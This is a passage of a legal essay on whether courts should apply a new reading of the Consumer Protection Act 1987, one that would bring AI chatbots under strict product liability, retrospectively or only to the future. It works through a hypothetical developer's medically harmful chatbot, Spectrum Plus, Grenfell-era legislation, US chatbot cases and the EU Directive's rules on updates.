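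Some of the bill's other provisions would affect actions taken before its start date. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and other safety records for at least six years after releasing a model. If they could not produce the records for the relevant period, a court could assume that the missing records were unfavorable to them. A company that deleted its 2025 test results before the law existed might therefore be at a disadvantage in a lawsuit over harm in 2028, although the judge would not have to make that assumption. The bill would also cancel contract terms that require other businesses to cover a developer's liability under it, and it makes no exception for contracts signed before it took effect.

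However, the Future of Life Institute's bill would have courts judge a model by the state of the art at the time of the developer's conduct. This gives older models some protection, though following the common practice of the time would not be a complete defence. The bill also preserves every claim that existing state law allows, so, as in Europe, a person hurt before the start date could still ask a court to hold that the old law covered AI all along.

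A bill can go further and apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even one over earlier harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, appears to take this approach. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Such a clause resembles the ordinary effect of a judgment, except that it does not affect cases already in court.

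To compare the options, suppose Parliament extends strict liability to AI from 1 January 2030. One child suffers liver damage in 2026 because of Larkspur's 2025 chatbot, and another is hurt by the same version in 2031. The first child's family has not sued before the Act takes effect.

| Event that must follow the start date | Child hurt in 2026 | Child hurt in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Release or supply | Not covered | Not covered |
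| Injury | Not covered | Covered |
| Lawsuit | Covered | Covered |

The choice between the first two rows will probably matter most in practice. Using the date of release, as the EU did, gives developers the clearest protection, but it could leave people without a strict liability claim for as long as old models remain in use. Using the date of injury gives everyone hurt on the same day the same rights, whichever version they were using.

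### When Parliament reaches back

AI companies may prefer legislation because new Acts usually apply to future conduct. But Parliament can change the consequences of what people did decades ago, as it did after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London.

Since the 1970s, the Defective Premises Act has required builders, designers and developers to make sure that new homes are fit to live in. Owners had six years from completion to sue. When inspectors found dangerous cladding and other defects in hundreds of blocks after the Grenfell Tower fire, many owners were too late. The Building Safety Act 2022 gave them 30 years for homes completed before the change took effect in June 2022. A builder who had finished a block in 1995, and had been safe from such claims since 2001, could now be sued.

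The UK Supreme Court considered this change in May 2025, in URS Corporation v BDW Trading. BDW, a housebuilder, had hired URS, an engineering firm, to design the structure of several blocks of flats. After Grenfell, BDW reviewed its buildings and found serious design defects. It no longer owned the blocks, and the flat owners' time to sue had run out, but it paid for repairs and sued URS for negligence to recover the cost. URS argued that the longer time limit applied only to claims under the Defective Premises Act, and so could not support a negligence claim.

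All seven judges decided for BDW, and Lord Burrows wrote the main judgment with Lord Hamblen. The court held that the 30-year period also applied to other claims that depended on liability under the 1972 Act. Parliament had wanted to hold the people responsible for unsafe buildings to account, and URS's reading would have penalised developers who had made repairs without waiting to be sued. The court gave a retroactive provision a broad effect because Parliament had evidently intended it.

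This was still less drastic than creating a new liability. URS already owed duties when it designed the buildings, and Parliament changed only how long people had to enforce one of them. Larkspur would say that it had never been subject to strict liability.

But the Building Safety Act also created new liability for the past. It allowed people with an interest in a home to sue the manufacturer of a defective cladding product that had helped make the home unfit to live in, even if the product was installed up to 30 years earlier. Parliament limited this retrospective liability to cladding, the product most closely associated with the fire. For other construction products, the equivalent liability applied only to the future.

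Parliament also limited the retrospective effect of the longer period for claims under the Defective Premises Act. The change did not reopen cases that the parties had settled or a court had finally decided, and judges had to dismiss a revived claim if allowing it would breach the defendant's human rights. A court that reinterprets "goods" has no comparable freedom to write separate rules for each industry and type of claim.

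Developers who want Parliament to set the date are taking a political risk. If Parliament legislates after a quiet consultation, it will probably protect systems already on the market, as it protected products already supplied in 1988. If it legislates after an AI disaster, ministers may find it hard to explain to the victims why the system that hurt them is exempt.

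## Whether developers had a settled understanding to rely on

Larkspur's best argument for exempting its 2025 chatbot from the new reading is that lawyers at the time thought strict liability did not cover software. Larkspur needs to show that lawyers held a reasonably firm view of the 1987 Act, and that it acted on that view or was at least entitled to. The first point is easier to check, because lawyers publish their opinions and AI companies mostly keep theirs private.

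### What the word "goods" had settled

A lawyer advising Larkspur would have had to look beyond the ordinary meaning of "goods", because section 1 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* requires courts to construe Part 1 in line with the European directive that Parliament was implementing. The 1985 Directive covers "all movables", which is not much clearer, because the term includes a disc and arguably also a file.

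English judges had considered whether software was goods, but under other statutes. In the 1990s St Albans council sued the computer company ICL over a program that overstated how many people would pay a new local tax, which led the council to set the tax too low. In the Court of Appeal, Sir Iain Glidewell said that a disk carrying a program was goods but the program itself was not. An ICL employee had loaded the program without handing over a disk, so on this view the council had received no goods. His view was not necessary to the decision, because ICL had breached its contract either way.

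Parliament later made a similar distinction. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 defines goods as tangible movable items and gives buyers of "digital content" a separate set of rights. Larkspur could fairly argue that Parliament would not have needed a separate category if it had thought software was already goods.

But Software Incubator, a case about a sales agent, had the opposite outcome. The agent sold software that customers downloaded, and it could claim compensation for the end of its contract only if that software counted as "goods". A High Court judge held in 2016 that it did. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2018, and the UK Supreme Court referred the question to the European Court of Justice. That Court held in September 2021 that downloaded software could be goods if the customer paid for a permanent licence. It had rejected the claim over the horseradish advice in Krone only three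 months earlier.

Neither decision covers a free chatbot that runs on a company's own servers. Larkspur's users paid nothing and received no copy of the model, so their position is weaker than that of Software Incubator's customers. In early 2025 a careful lawyer could have told Larkspur that the Act probably did not apply, but could not have said that the point was settled.

The common view also oddly makes the Act's application depend on how software is supplied. *New tech, old law*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, gives the example of an AI system supplied on a CD-ROM, to which the Act would apply. If Larkspur had posted its model to parents on a disc, the family would have had a much easier claim. A company relying on such a distinction should expect somebody to challenge it.

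### What lawyers thought by the summer of 2026

On 31 July 2025 the Law Commission published a discussion paper on AI. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's concern that there may be cases where "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm an AI system causes. The same day, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Commission announced that it would review how the 1987 Act treats "pure software".

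Larkspur could cite both as support for the old understanding. The Commission would have had less reason to worry about gaps in liability if it thought strict liability already covered chatbots. The review also does not prove that the Commission found the law uncertain, since law reformers also review rules that are clear but out of date.

Practising lawyers expressed more direct doubts in 2026. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a draft statement on AI harms in January, and Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* said it was "not clear" how the Act applies to IT systems. Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* warned that the existing rules on defective products are "not so easily transposed" to AI.

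The taskforce, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, published its final statement on 7 July 2026. The barrister Matthew Lavy KC led the drafting team (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*).

The taskforce concluded that strict liability under the 1987 Act will generally apply only where AI forms part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car. As A&O Shearman report it, the Act will not generally apply where a company supplies the AI purely as software or a service. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), from SCL, a society of technology lawyers, gives the same account but adds that the position "could change", noting the Law Commission's review.

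The taskforce's July 2026 statement is the best evidence Larkspur has, although it does not bind any court. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects this one to be persuasive too. But Larkspur released its chatbot in 2025, so it cannot have relied on the statement. At most, Larkspur can argue that the taskforce later confirmed what most lawyers already thought.

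### The liability developers should have expected anyway

The taskforce gave developers much less reassurance about negligence. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that there is "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot apply to harm from AI failures.

The taskforce thought that the developer of a general-purpose model would probably not owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The developer of a narrower application might owe one if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to happen and cause harm, and were hard for users to spot. Issuing updates to fix risks could make a duty more likely. A&O Shearman found this last point surprising, because it seems to penalise developers for making their software safer, but noted that it has some support in a Court of Appeal case about bitcoin software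 developers. The firm also thought that developers' fear of being found careless would outweigh any temptation to stop issuing updates.

Developers' exposure to liability grows as their AI systems do more by themselves. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce was more lenient about deliberate misuse by others, comparing the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer. A developer that released a dangerous system without suitable safeguards might still be liable for creating a "source of danger", but the taskforce expected such cases to be rare.

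Larkspur built its own chatbot and advertised it to busy parents, so asking about a child's medicine was an obvious use. In 2025 it had good reason to expect a negligence claim if the chatbot stated the wrong dose. Under the old understanding of the Act, Larkspur could rely only on the claimant having to prove fault.

The reliance claim is therefore narrower than it first appears. A new reading would also make Larkspur pay when it had taken reasonable care, and when it had been careless but the family could not prove it. The company can reasonably say it did not budget for the first kind of case. But it can hardly ask a court to protect its expectation that people it had injured through carelessness would lack the evidence to win.

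### What American courts were doing

Developers who sold in the United States had earlier warnings, although these were also mixed. In October 2023 a Los Angeles judge dismissed strict product liability claims against social media companies because she did not consider their platforms products, but she let negligence claims continue. About a month later, in similar lawsuits, a federal judge in Oakland examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed some of the product claims. In Doe v Lyft (2024), a federal court in Kansas let a passenger pursue a product liability claim over the design of Lyft's ride-hailing app.

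The first prominent ruling about a chatbot came in Garcia v Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss Garcia's product liability claims. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, but not where it concerned the ideas and expressions in the conversations.

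That distinction might make things difficult for a family like the one suing Larkspur. A wrong dose is part of what the chatbot told the father, so Larkspur would call it content. The family would do better to complain about a missing safeguard, such as a check on answers about children's medicines. Conway's ruling was also only preliminary, and it let the case continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury or appeal court could consider whether she was right.

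Two months later, juries decided the first big social media cases. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent over the design of their platforms, in a claim by a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The verdicts gave software companies reason to expect that jurors would blame them for harmful design. But neither verdict depended on calling a platform a product, so the question that matters most to Larkspur remained open.

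In the United States, then, an AI claim pleaded as a product liability claim has some chance of getting past the first stage. Whether it succeeds may depend on the state and on how the lawyers describe the defect. An English court would not have to follow these rulings, but a developer with American customers could hardly say that nobody had suggested a chatbot might be a product.

### What developers did about it

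AI companies appear to have said almost nothing in public about the 1987 Act, so any understanding they had of it must be inferred from their conduct, starting with their contracts. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, and OpenAI's general terms of use have capped its liability to a user at the greater of $100 or a year's payments.

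Companies that write such terms clearly expect that someone may sue them, but the terms do not show what the companies expected under the 1987 Act. A limit on liability is useful against contract and negligence claims whether or not software is a product, so a developer that was certain the Act did not apply might have used the same wording as one that was worried that it might.

Insurance should be more informative, because insurers must price the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. This suggests that they expected claims, or at least could not estimate them. But an exclusion for everything connected with AI does not show whether the insurers were worried about negligence or strict liability.

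By December 2025, insurers and industry groups in Britain were among those who had told the Law Commission that product liability law needed reform. In April 2026 the law firm Osborne Clarke advised software developers to check how a wider liability regime could affect their existing products and insurance. The industry was therefore paying attention to the Act by April 2026, but this doesn't show whether anyone had relied on it in 2025.

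The companies themselves may have better evidence. Suppose that in March 2025 an insurer had offered Larkspur two policies, one for negligence alone and a more expensive one that included strict liability, and the finance director had bought the cheaper policy on legal advice. That would be actual reliance, and the difference in premiums would help measure it. If the directors had never discussed the Act, or had released the chatbot mainly because a competitor was about to release one, the company would have lost little by misunderstanding the law.

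### When the warning became clear

Warnings about AI liability began early. Vos, quoted by Legal IT Insider, said lawyers and users had worried about developers' liability since generative AI arrived in 2022. The European Commission proposed its new product liability rules in September 2022. Freshfields' *UK product liability reform* (2025) describes years of speculation about whether Britain would follow, including a "false start" in 2023.

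Most of this warned developers that Parliament might change the law, not that judges might decide the existing law already covered software. If an official proposes to add software to a statute, a developer may reasonably infer that the statute does not already cover it and that any change will have a start date. Larkspur could argue that the campaign for reform made the old understanding look safer to rely on.

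The Law Commission notes that there were few reported cases under the Act, so developers had little warning from judges. Still, specialists could have seen from the Software Incubator litigation in 2021 that courts disagreed about downloaded software. The fairest date for treating the whole industry as on notice is probably 31 July 2025, when the Law Commission announced its review of pure software. After that, a company launching a chatbot in Britain had little excuse for thinking the question was settled. Larkspur therefore has a respectable claim to reliance if it released its chatbot in March 2025, but a poor one if it did so in October.

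A developer that launched in August 2026 could cite the taskforce's statement, which supported the old understanding better than anything available in 2025. But anyone who read a summary like SCL's would also have learned that the legal position might change.

### Beswick's three questions

Beswick's doubts about reliance apply even to a well-documented claim. He accepts that protecting reliance is the core argument for future-only rulings, but thinks the argument fails once one asks what counts as reliance, whose reliance matters and when a court should measure it.

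A test of actual reliance would make each developer's position depend on the legal advice it had taken. Beswick objects that the law cannot mean one thing for people who studied it and the opposite for everyone else. He also quotes another scholar's view that it may be "pure romanticism" to suppose that most people give the law much weight when deciding what to do.

Constructive reliance avoids this problem, but judges then have to guess what a whole industry expected, and Beswick doubts that people expect the law to stay the same. He cites Lady Justice Arden's remark that informed parties know that statute and common law "develop over time". A well-advised developer in 2025 would have seen a low but real risk that a court would read liability law to include software. If the developer chose to run that risk, it is hard to see why the injured child should bear the resulting loss.

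This objection can go too far. Nobody can insure against every possible change in the law, and if a small risk always defeated reliance, no one could rely on anything. A better test might be whether the risk was large enough that a sensible company would have spent money to address it. On the evidence above, it is doubtful that the risk was that large in March 2025, but it likely was by the autumn.

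Beswick considers whose reliance should count by comparing the debenture case with the litigation over barristers' immunity. Barristers relied on the immunity, while their clients relied on the principle that professionals must take care. He asks why a court should prefer the expectations of the side whose legal argument it has just rejected. In the Larkspur case, the daughter did not rely on anything. Her father probably had no view of the 1987 Act, but he trusted a product that the company had recommended to parents.

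A business that built a medical app on Larkspur's model may also have relied on the assumption that injured patients would have to prove fault, and agreed on that basis to cover Larkspur's losses from lawsuits. If the court applies the new reading retrospectively, the business could have to cover those losses even where patients have not proved fault, which neither company expected. It deserves more sympathy than Larkspur, especially if it could not negotiate the contract.

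Finally, whether a developer had a settled understanding to rely on may depend on the date at which a court assesses it. Beswick says the natural choice is the time of the transaction, and quotes an American judge, Roger Traynor, who thought a party could "hardly make a plausible case" for relying on an already dubious precedent. A loan has an obvious transaction date, but a chatbot has at least two possible dates, the day the company released it and the day the father asked his question. Larkspur may have had good grounds for confidence at release, but by 2026 it knew about the Law Commission's review and was still answering questions from parents.

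Beswick argues that a taxpayer who pays a tax without protest and challenges it later, within the time limit, should not do worse than one who objected at once. Similarly, the father's failure to question Larkspur's legal position before his daughter fell ill is not evidence of what he had accepted.

### Banks and developers compared

The banks' claim in Re Spectrum Plus is the obvious comparison because the Lords thought it fell far short of justifying a prospective-only ruling. The banks had relied on Siebe Gorman to put them ahead of other creditors. At first sight, the AI developers' claim is weaker.

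| Point of comparison | Banks | AI developers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Court decision in their favour | One High Court judgment on the same form of debenture | None on software under the 1987 Act |
| Years of use | 25 | About 37 for software, under three for chatbots like Larkspur's |
| Standard documents | Debentures modelled on the judgment | Terms of use that cannot exclude the Act |
| Warnings | Conflicting judgments from the mid-1980s | Mixed rulings under other laws, then an official review |
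| Had those who would lose out agreed? | No, they were other creditors | Users perhaps, but not the child |

The most damaging difference is that developers have no precedent, whereas the banks in Re Spectrum Plus had a High Court judgment on the wording they used, and the Lords still refused to protect them.

The High Court and the Court of Appeal disagreed over Software Incubator, which suggests that "goods" has no obvious meaning. This weakens an argument developers might make, that the 1987 Act was safer to rely on than Siebe Gorman. They could say that Siebe Gorman was open to attack because the judge had explained so little, whereas anyone can read the Act and see that it does not mention software.

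How many years of use developers can claim depends on the starting date. The Act came into force in 1988, and software companies had traded under it for longer than banks had used Siebe Gorman. But for much of that time ordinary consumer programs were unlikely to injure anyone, so the shortage of lawsuits is weak evidence of how a court would have decided one. Chatbots that give families medical advice had been widely available for less than three years.

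The banks also had better evidence than Larkspur that they acted on the law. They copied the Siebe Gorman wording into their debentures to get the priority it seemed to give them, yet the ruling in Spectrum still applied to them. No clause in Larkspur's terms depends on the meaning of "goods" in the same way. Larkspur would have to prove reliance from its prices, insurance or internal advice, which is possible but harder.

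Developers had somewhat less warning than the banks, which had the Agnew judgment against them from 2001. Before the summer of 2025, a developer's only warning came from scattered cases on agents and council software, and most experts leaned towards its position. A court concerned mainly with surprise might be more sympathetic to a developer that released its chatbot in early 2025 than to a bank that lent money in 2003.

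The case for both banks and developers is weaker because the people affected did not consent to the terms. Beswick observes that the bank and Spectrum both believed their agreement created a fixed charge. Other creditors, who had never signed the debenture, disputed this, and their interests prevailed over what the bank and Spectrum had intended. A child who is harmed by a chatbot but accepted no terms herself is in a similar position to those creditors.

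Larkspur's position differs from the banks' in how much each could lose. A bank that lost its fixed charge still had a floating one, and its loss could not exceed the money it had lent. Larkspur would face a new kind of liability for a product it had given away, and the Act sets no upper limit on damages. Compensation for one child with permanent liver damage could be many times the £16,136 that Spectrum owed its preferential creditors. If thousands of families had claims, Larkspur might meet Lord Nicholls's test for an exceptional case more easily than the banks could.

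But Larkspur would owe a large sum only if the chatbot had injured many people. In Re Spectrum Plus, a future-only ruling would have cost the tax authorities and some unpaid employees money. Here it would deny a strict liability claim to everyone the chatbot had already hurt, including those who could not prove negligence. A future-only ruling therefore becomes harder to justify as the number of injuries, and the cost to Larkspur of a retrospective ruling, increases.

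Lord Nicholls's description of banks as "sophisticated operators" fits the largest AI companies well, since they employ many lawyers and follow liability cases around the world. It is a much poorer fit for a three-person company that published a small open-weight model in February 2025. That company could show more genuine surprise and hardship than Larkspur, but an ordinary judgment on the meaning of "goods" would apply to both in the same way.

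## What counts as an already-deployed AI system

A future-only ruling could spare the three-person company some of the hardship of an ordinary judgment, but the court would first have to choose a cut-off event, whose date decides whether the old understanding or the new reading applies. The court could choose the day Larkspur released its chatbot, the day Larkspur last made a major change to it, or the day the father typed his question.

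Even a bank loan can lack a single obvious date. Spectrum's debenture secured an overdraft, so the company borrowed more each time it drew on the account. A bank that kept lending under a 2003 debenture after the June 2005 ruling would have advanced new money knowing about the ruling. The cut-off NatWest proposed would apparently still have given those advances the old priority. The same problem arises each time somebody uses a hosted model.

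### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's own servers. The developer can change it or switch it off at any time, so keeping it online is a continuing decision. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't change their copies or switch them off.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments should treat open-weight models, adds that users can get round the safeguards by training the model further (fine-tuning) or by wording their requests cleverly. MPs also raised the loss of control in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), which lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety.

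A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, but it can still remove the files from its own download page.

It is harder to say when a developer supplies a hosted model. Even if the court accepted that giving someone access to a chatbot is a kind of supply, it could hold that Larkspur supplied the chatbot once, when the father opened his account, or again with every conversation. The Law Commission's key proposals for redefining supply do not specify how often a developer supplies a hosted model.

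The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* already covers one continuously supplied product, electricity. The relevant date is when the producer generated it, so a customer who joined in 1995 receives new electricity every day. The family could argue that Larkspur also generates each answer on demand. Larkspur would reply that Parliament wrote this rule only for electricity, and that the product here is the model, which stays the same from one answer to the next. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a factory that sells the same kettle design for ten years still supplies a new product with each kettle, although a kettle buyer, unlike a user of Larkspur's model, takes an object away.

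### Safety at the time of supply

The date of supply matters even if the court makes an ordinary retrospective ruling, because it affects how safe people were entitled to expect the product to be. Under the Act, a product is not defective merely because a later one is safer.

A barristers' guide, 2TG's *A Practical Guide to the Consumer Protection Act* (2022), explains that the court has to assess these expectations as they stood at that time. But the court may use everything people have since learned about the product itself. Suppose researchers test the chatbot in 2027 and find that it gives a dangerous dose in one of every 200 answers. The family could use that finding to show how unsafe the chatbot was in 2026. They could not win just by showing that chatbots in 2028 hardly ever make such mistakes.

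An ordinary ruling in 2028 would therefore be less harsh than developers might fear. It would make Larkspur strictly liable for 2026, but would judge safety by what people could expect that year. Larkspur would also keep its defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

If each conversation is a new supply, however, that standard keeps changing. A court could ask what parents were entitled to expect in July 2028, when rival chatbots might check a child's weight before mentioning a dose. Larkspur would have to meet the newer standard with the older model, and its defence that the defect was undiscoverable would depend on what was known in 2028.

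### The ten-year limit

The date of supply also starts the Act's ten-year limit on claims, known as the long-stop. This limit is in section 11A of the Limitation Act 1980. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls the limit "absolute" because it applies whether or not the injured person knew they had a claim. It can extinguish a claim before the injury happens.

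*Wilson v Beko* (Foster, 2019) describes one such case. The product reached Mr Wilson in 2005, and the claimants sued too late to use Part 1 of the 1987 Act. They had to argue instead that another section of the Act, and a set of regulations from 1994, gave them a claim.

If someone downloads a model from the developer in April 2026, the claim expires in April 2036. For a hosted model, the expiry date depends on how often the developer supplies it. If Larkspur supplied its chatbot only at release in 2025, every claim expires in 2035, including that of a child who fell ill the week before the deadline. If it supplies the chatbot with each conversation, each user has ten years from that conversation, and Larkspur's exposure continues for as long as it keeps the chatbot online.

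The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked whether products that change through repeated updates cause difficulties with the long-stop. The Commission now proposes a restart of the long-stop, under which a model released in March 2026 and substantially modified by its developer in August 2028 could give rise to claims until August 2038.

The Commission would also extend the period to 25 years for latent harm, which takes a long time to show. Suppose a chatbot supplied in 2026 recommends a herbal remedy that slowly damages a user's kidneys, and doctors discover the damage in 2040. Under the present law, the claim would have expired in 2036. With the longer period, the user could sue until 2051.

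### When an update makes a new product

The European Union's new Directive deals with changing products in much more detail than the 1987 Act. It covers software whether people install it or reach it through the cloud. Its central idea is the "manufacturer's control", which continues for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A court assessing a product's safety may consider the moment it left that control, rather than when it went on sale. For a hosted chatbot, that moment may not come until the developer shuts it down.

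Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It can't do so if the defect came from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The preamble adds that this imposes no duty to provide updates, and that a manufacturer is not to blame if it supplies an update and the owner doesn't install it.

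These rules fit hosted models well but are harder to apply to open-weight ones. Larkspur could publish a corrected file, so a claimant might say Larkspur can still supply updates and has never given up control. Larkspur would answer that a second file is a new product, since it changes nothing on the machines that run the first. The definition helps the claimant because it refers to the ability to supply an update, not to install it.

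An update can be large enough to create a new product. Under the Directive, product safety rules decide which modifications are "substantial". If they set no threshold, the modification must meet two conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee
- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk

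If Larkspur lets its chatbot order medicines from a pharmacy, the chatbot has a different purpose and can cause harm in a new way, so the change is probably substantial unless Larkspur had planned for it. A correction that only makes the chatbot's answers about doses more accurate probably isn't substantial. The preamble's test is looser, and a change to either the product's functions or its risks alone is apparently enough to meet it. A court would normally give more weight to the article.

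A developer could exploit the first condition by writing a very broad risk assessment at the start and later saying that it had foreseen almost everything. Small updates are also a problem, because Larkspur might adjust its model every week for two years without ever making a substantial modification, yet end up with something its first users would hardly recognise.

If an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies a product, the preamble treats the modified product as made available when the change happens. The new rules would therefore probably cover a chatbot that Larkspur released in France in 2025, before the Directive's start date, and substantially modified in 2027.

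### Four people and one model

To see what difference the cut-off event makes, suppose Larkspur releases a second model in March 2026. Larkspur runs one version on its own servers and also publishes the model's files. On 1 June 2028 the Supreme Court adopts the new reading of the Act. In August 2028 Larkspur substantially modifies the hosted version, but that version still gives bad medical advice.

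Four people follow such advice and suffer liver damage. Anna uses the hosted version in August 2026, Ben in July 2028 and Cara in September 2028. Dan falls ill in September 2028 after using a copy he downloaded from Larkspur in April 2026. The table shows who could claim strict liability under each rule, assuming that the model was defective and that only events after the ruling count.

| Cut-off event | Anna (hosted, Aug 2026) | Ben (hosted, July 2028) | Cara (hosted, Sept 2028) | Dan (downloaded copy, Sept 2028) |
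|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | No | No | No | No |
| Last substantial modification | No | No | Yes | No |
| Each supply | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Injury | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| None (ordinary judgment) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If first release is the cut-off event, nobody can claim, because Larkspur released the model more than two years before the ruling. This is an odd result for Cara, since Larkspur had substantially changed the model only a month before she used it. A developer could also keep its exemption for years by improving an old model under the same name.

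Using the last substantial modification corrects this for Cara. The court has to look at the version each person used, so the August changes don't help Ben, who used the older version in July, or Dan, whose copy never changed.

If the court looks at each supply, and treats every use of a hosted model as a supply, Ben can claim as well as Cara, because Larkspur supplied the chatbot to both of them after the ruling. Dan and Anna can't claim, because Larkspur supplied Dan's copy in April 2026 and Anna's conversation took place that August, both before the ruling.

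If the test is the date of injury, the new reading also covers Dan, who fell ill at about the same time as Cara, and leaves out only Anna. She can claim only if the court makes an ordinary judgment and she is still within the time limits. The age of the model, the supply and the injury would then not matter.

For a hosted model, the dates of supply and injury are usually close together, but they can fall on either side of the ruling. A mother might ask about a dose on 30 May 2028 and give her son too much medicine until 3 June. The court would then have to decide when his liver was damaged, which the doctors might not know. The Act treats damage to property as occurring when an owner first knows the important facts about it, so a homeowner who discovered in July that an AI system had ruined the heating in May could benefit from an injury-based cut-off. Part 1 has no matching rule for personal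 injury.

Dan's position is more complicated if a start-up fine-tuned the model and supplied it to him in August 2028. If the fine-tuning caused the bad advice, Larkspur could say that the defect did not exist when it published the files. Under the Directive, the start-up would count as a manufacturer if it modified the model substantially, but it would not be liable for a defect in a part it had not changed. If the defect was in such a part, British law adopted the same rule and a court used supply as the cut-off event, Dan might have no strict liability claim against either company. Larkspur would have supplied the model before the ruling, and the start-up, which supplied it afterwards, would not have caused the defect. Dan would do better if the start-up had sold the model under its own brand, because the 1987 Act makes it liable as a producer.

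### Matching the date to the reliance

A court that wanted to protect reliance would need to know which decision Larkspur had based on the old understanding. If Larkspur says it would never have published the files had it expected strict liability, that decision was publication. Larkspur cannot take back Dan's copy, which is a good reason to exempt copies downloaded before the ruling, but not a copy that Larkspur offers on its website in July 2028. A test based on the date of each supply would exempt only the earlier copies, whereas a test based on the date of first release would exempt the July 2028 copy too. If Dan had instead taken a copy from a stranger's website in July 2028, Larkspur would say that its own supply had ended with the person who first downloaded the file.

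Claims of reliance based on price or insurance hold for less time. Suppose Larkspur bought a cheap one-year policy in January 2026 because it expected only negligence claims. That expectation explains why it had too little cover for Anna's injury, but by 2028 it could have bought a better policy if an insurer was willing to sell one. Reliance of this kind supports a cut-off based on the date of supply or, if Larkspur's policy covered injuries during the policy year, the date of injury. In that case, even Dan's injury might have been insurable in September 2028, although Larkspur had lost control of his copy long before.

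Using the date of the last substantial modification fits a developer's argument that it designed and tested a particular version under the old understanding. Rebuilding the model gives the developer a natural opportunity to test it again. But Larkspur could also have retested the old version in June 2028, so this argument does not really explain why Ben should go without compensation.

Parliament's choice in 1988 also supports using the date of supply, because manufacturers got no exemption for kettles they supplied after the start date, even if they had been making the same design for years. A court that permanently exempted a hosted model because of its release date would be more generous to AI developers than Parliament was to manufacturers.

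### Staying online after the ruling

Reliance is hardest to accept as an excuse in Ben's case. By July 2028 Larkspur knew that the Act covered its chatbot, and it could have taken the chatbot offline, blocked questions about medicines, added a clear warning or bought more insurance. Ben asked his question after the judgment, so Larkspur cannot complain that the ruling came too late for it to act.

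Larkspur might argue that it spent heavily on training the model in 2025 and expected several years of income under the old understanding of the law. The kettle manufacturers could have said the same of their factories. A change in the law may make an investment less profitable, but that alone does not show that the investor should be free to go on injuring people under the old rules.

It could more reasonably ask for time. Testing a model properly may take weeks, and switching it off overnight could harm people who depend on it. A court might allow a short grace period, like the 90 days in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. Counting from 1 June, that would end on 30 August 2028. If the court used supply as the cut-off event, Ben would then lose his strict liability claim and Cara would keep hers. However, legislatures normally set such periods, and a judge would struggle to find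 a legal reason to prefer 90 days to 30 or 180.

Existing contracts give developers a better excuse. Suppose that in January 2027 Larkspur had promised a chain of clinics three years' access at a fixed price. It could not withdraw the chatbot or charge more in June 2028 without breaking the contract. Its position would be close to that of a bank that had committed to a loan. But Larkspur would probably still control the model and could make it safer, and the clinics' patients never agreed to the fixed price.

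The three-person company that published its model in February 2025 has a stronger case than Larkspur if it removes the files from its website promptly after the ruling, because it then supplies no more copies. A court that wanted to protect it could use the date of supply as the cutoff, which would exempt every copy downloaded before the ruling while still holding Larkspur liable to Ben and Cara. But Dan, and anyone else who fell ill later because of an old copy, would have to prove negligence.

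## How the choice affects safety spending and who bears the loss

A ruling in 2028 can change what other developers expect the next time the law is uncertain, and therefore how much they spend on safety before the law clearly requires it, even though it comes too late to affect how carefully Larkspur tested its chatbot in 2025.

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that the risk of legal change is in many ways like any other business risk. He restated the argument in *Transition Policy* (2003), using floods as an illustration. A company that builds beside a river should allow for the chance of losing the building. If it expects the government to pay for flood damage, it will build too much there, because taxpayers bear part of the loss while the company keeps the profits from dry years. Kaplow thinks exempting a company from new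 liability has the same effect.

If a product was dangerous all along and the authorities only found out later, Kaplow would make the producer pay for the earlier harm too. Otherwise producers will plan only for harm that happens after the discovery. He would not impose this earlier liability if the product became harmful only when someone invented a technology it interfered with, because it harmed nobody before then. A chatbot that recommends several times the safe dose was as dangerous in 2026 as in 2028, so Kaplow's reasoning supports the family's claim.

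Kaplow also considers arguments from reliance circular. People who relied on the old law can reasonably expect protection only if courts have a policy of giving it, so a court cannot use those expectations to decide which policy to adopt.

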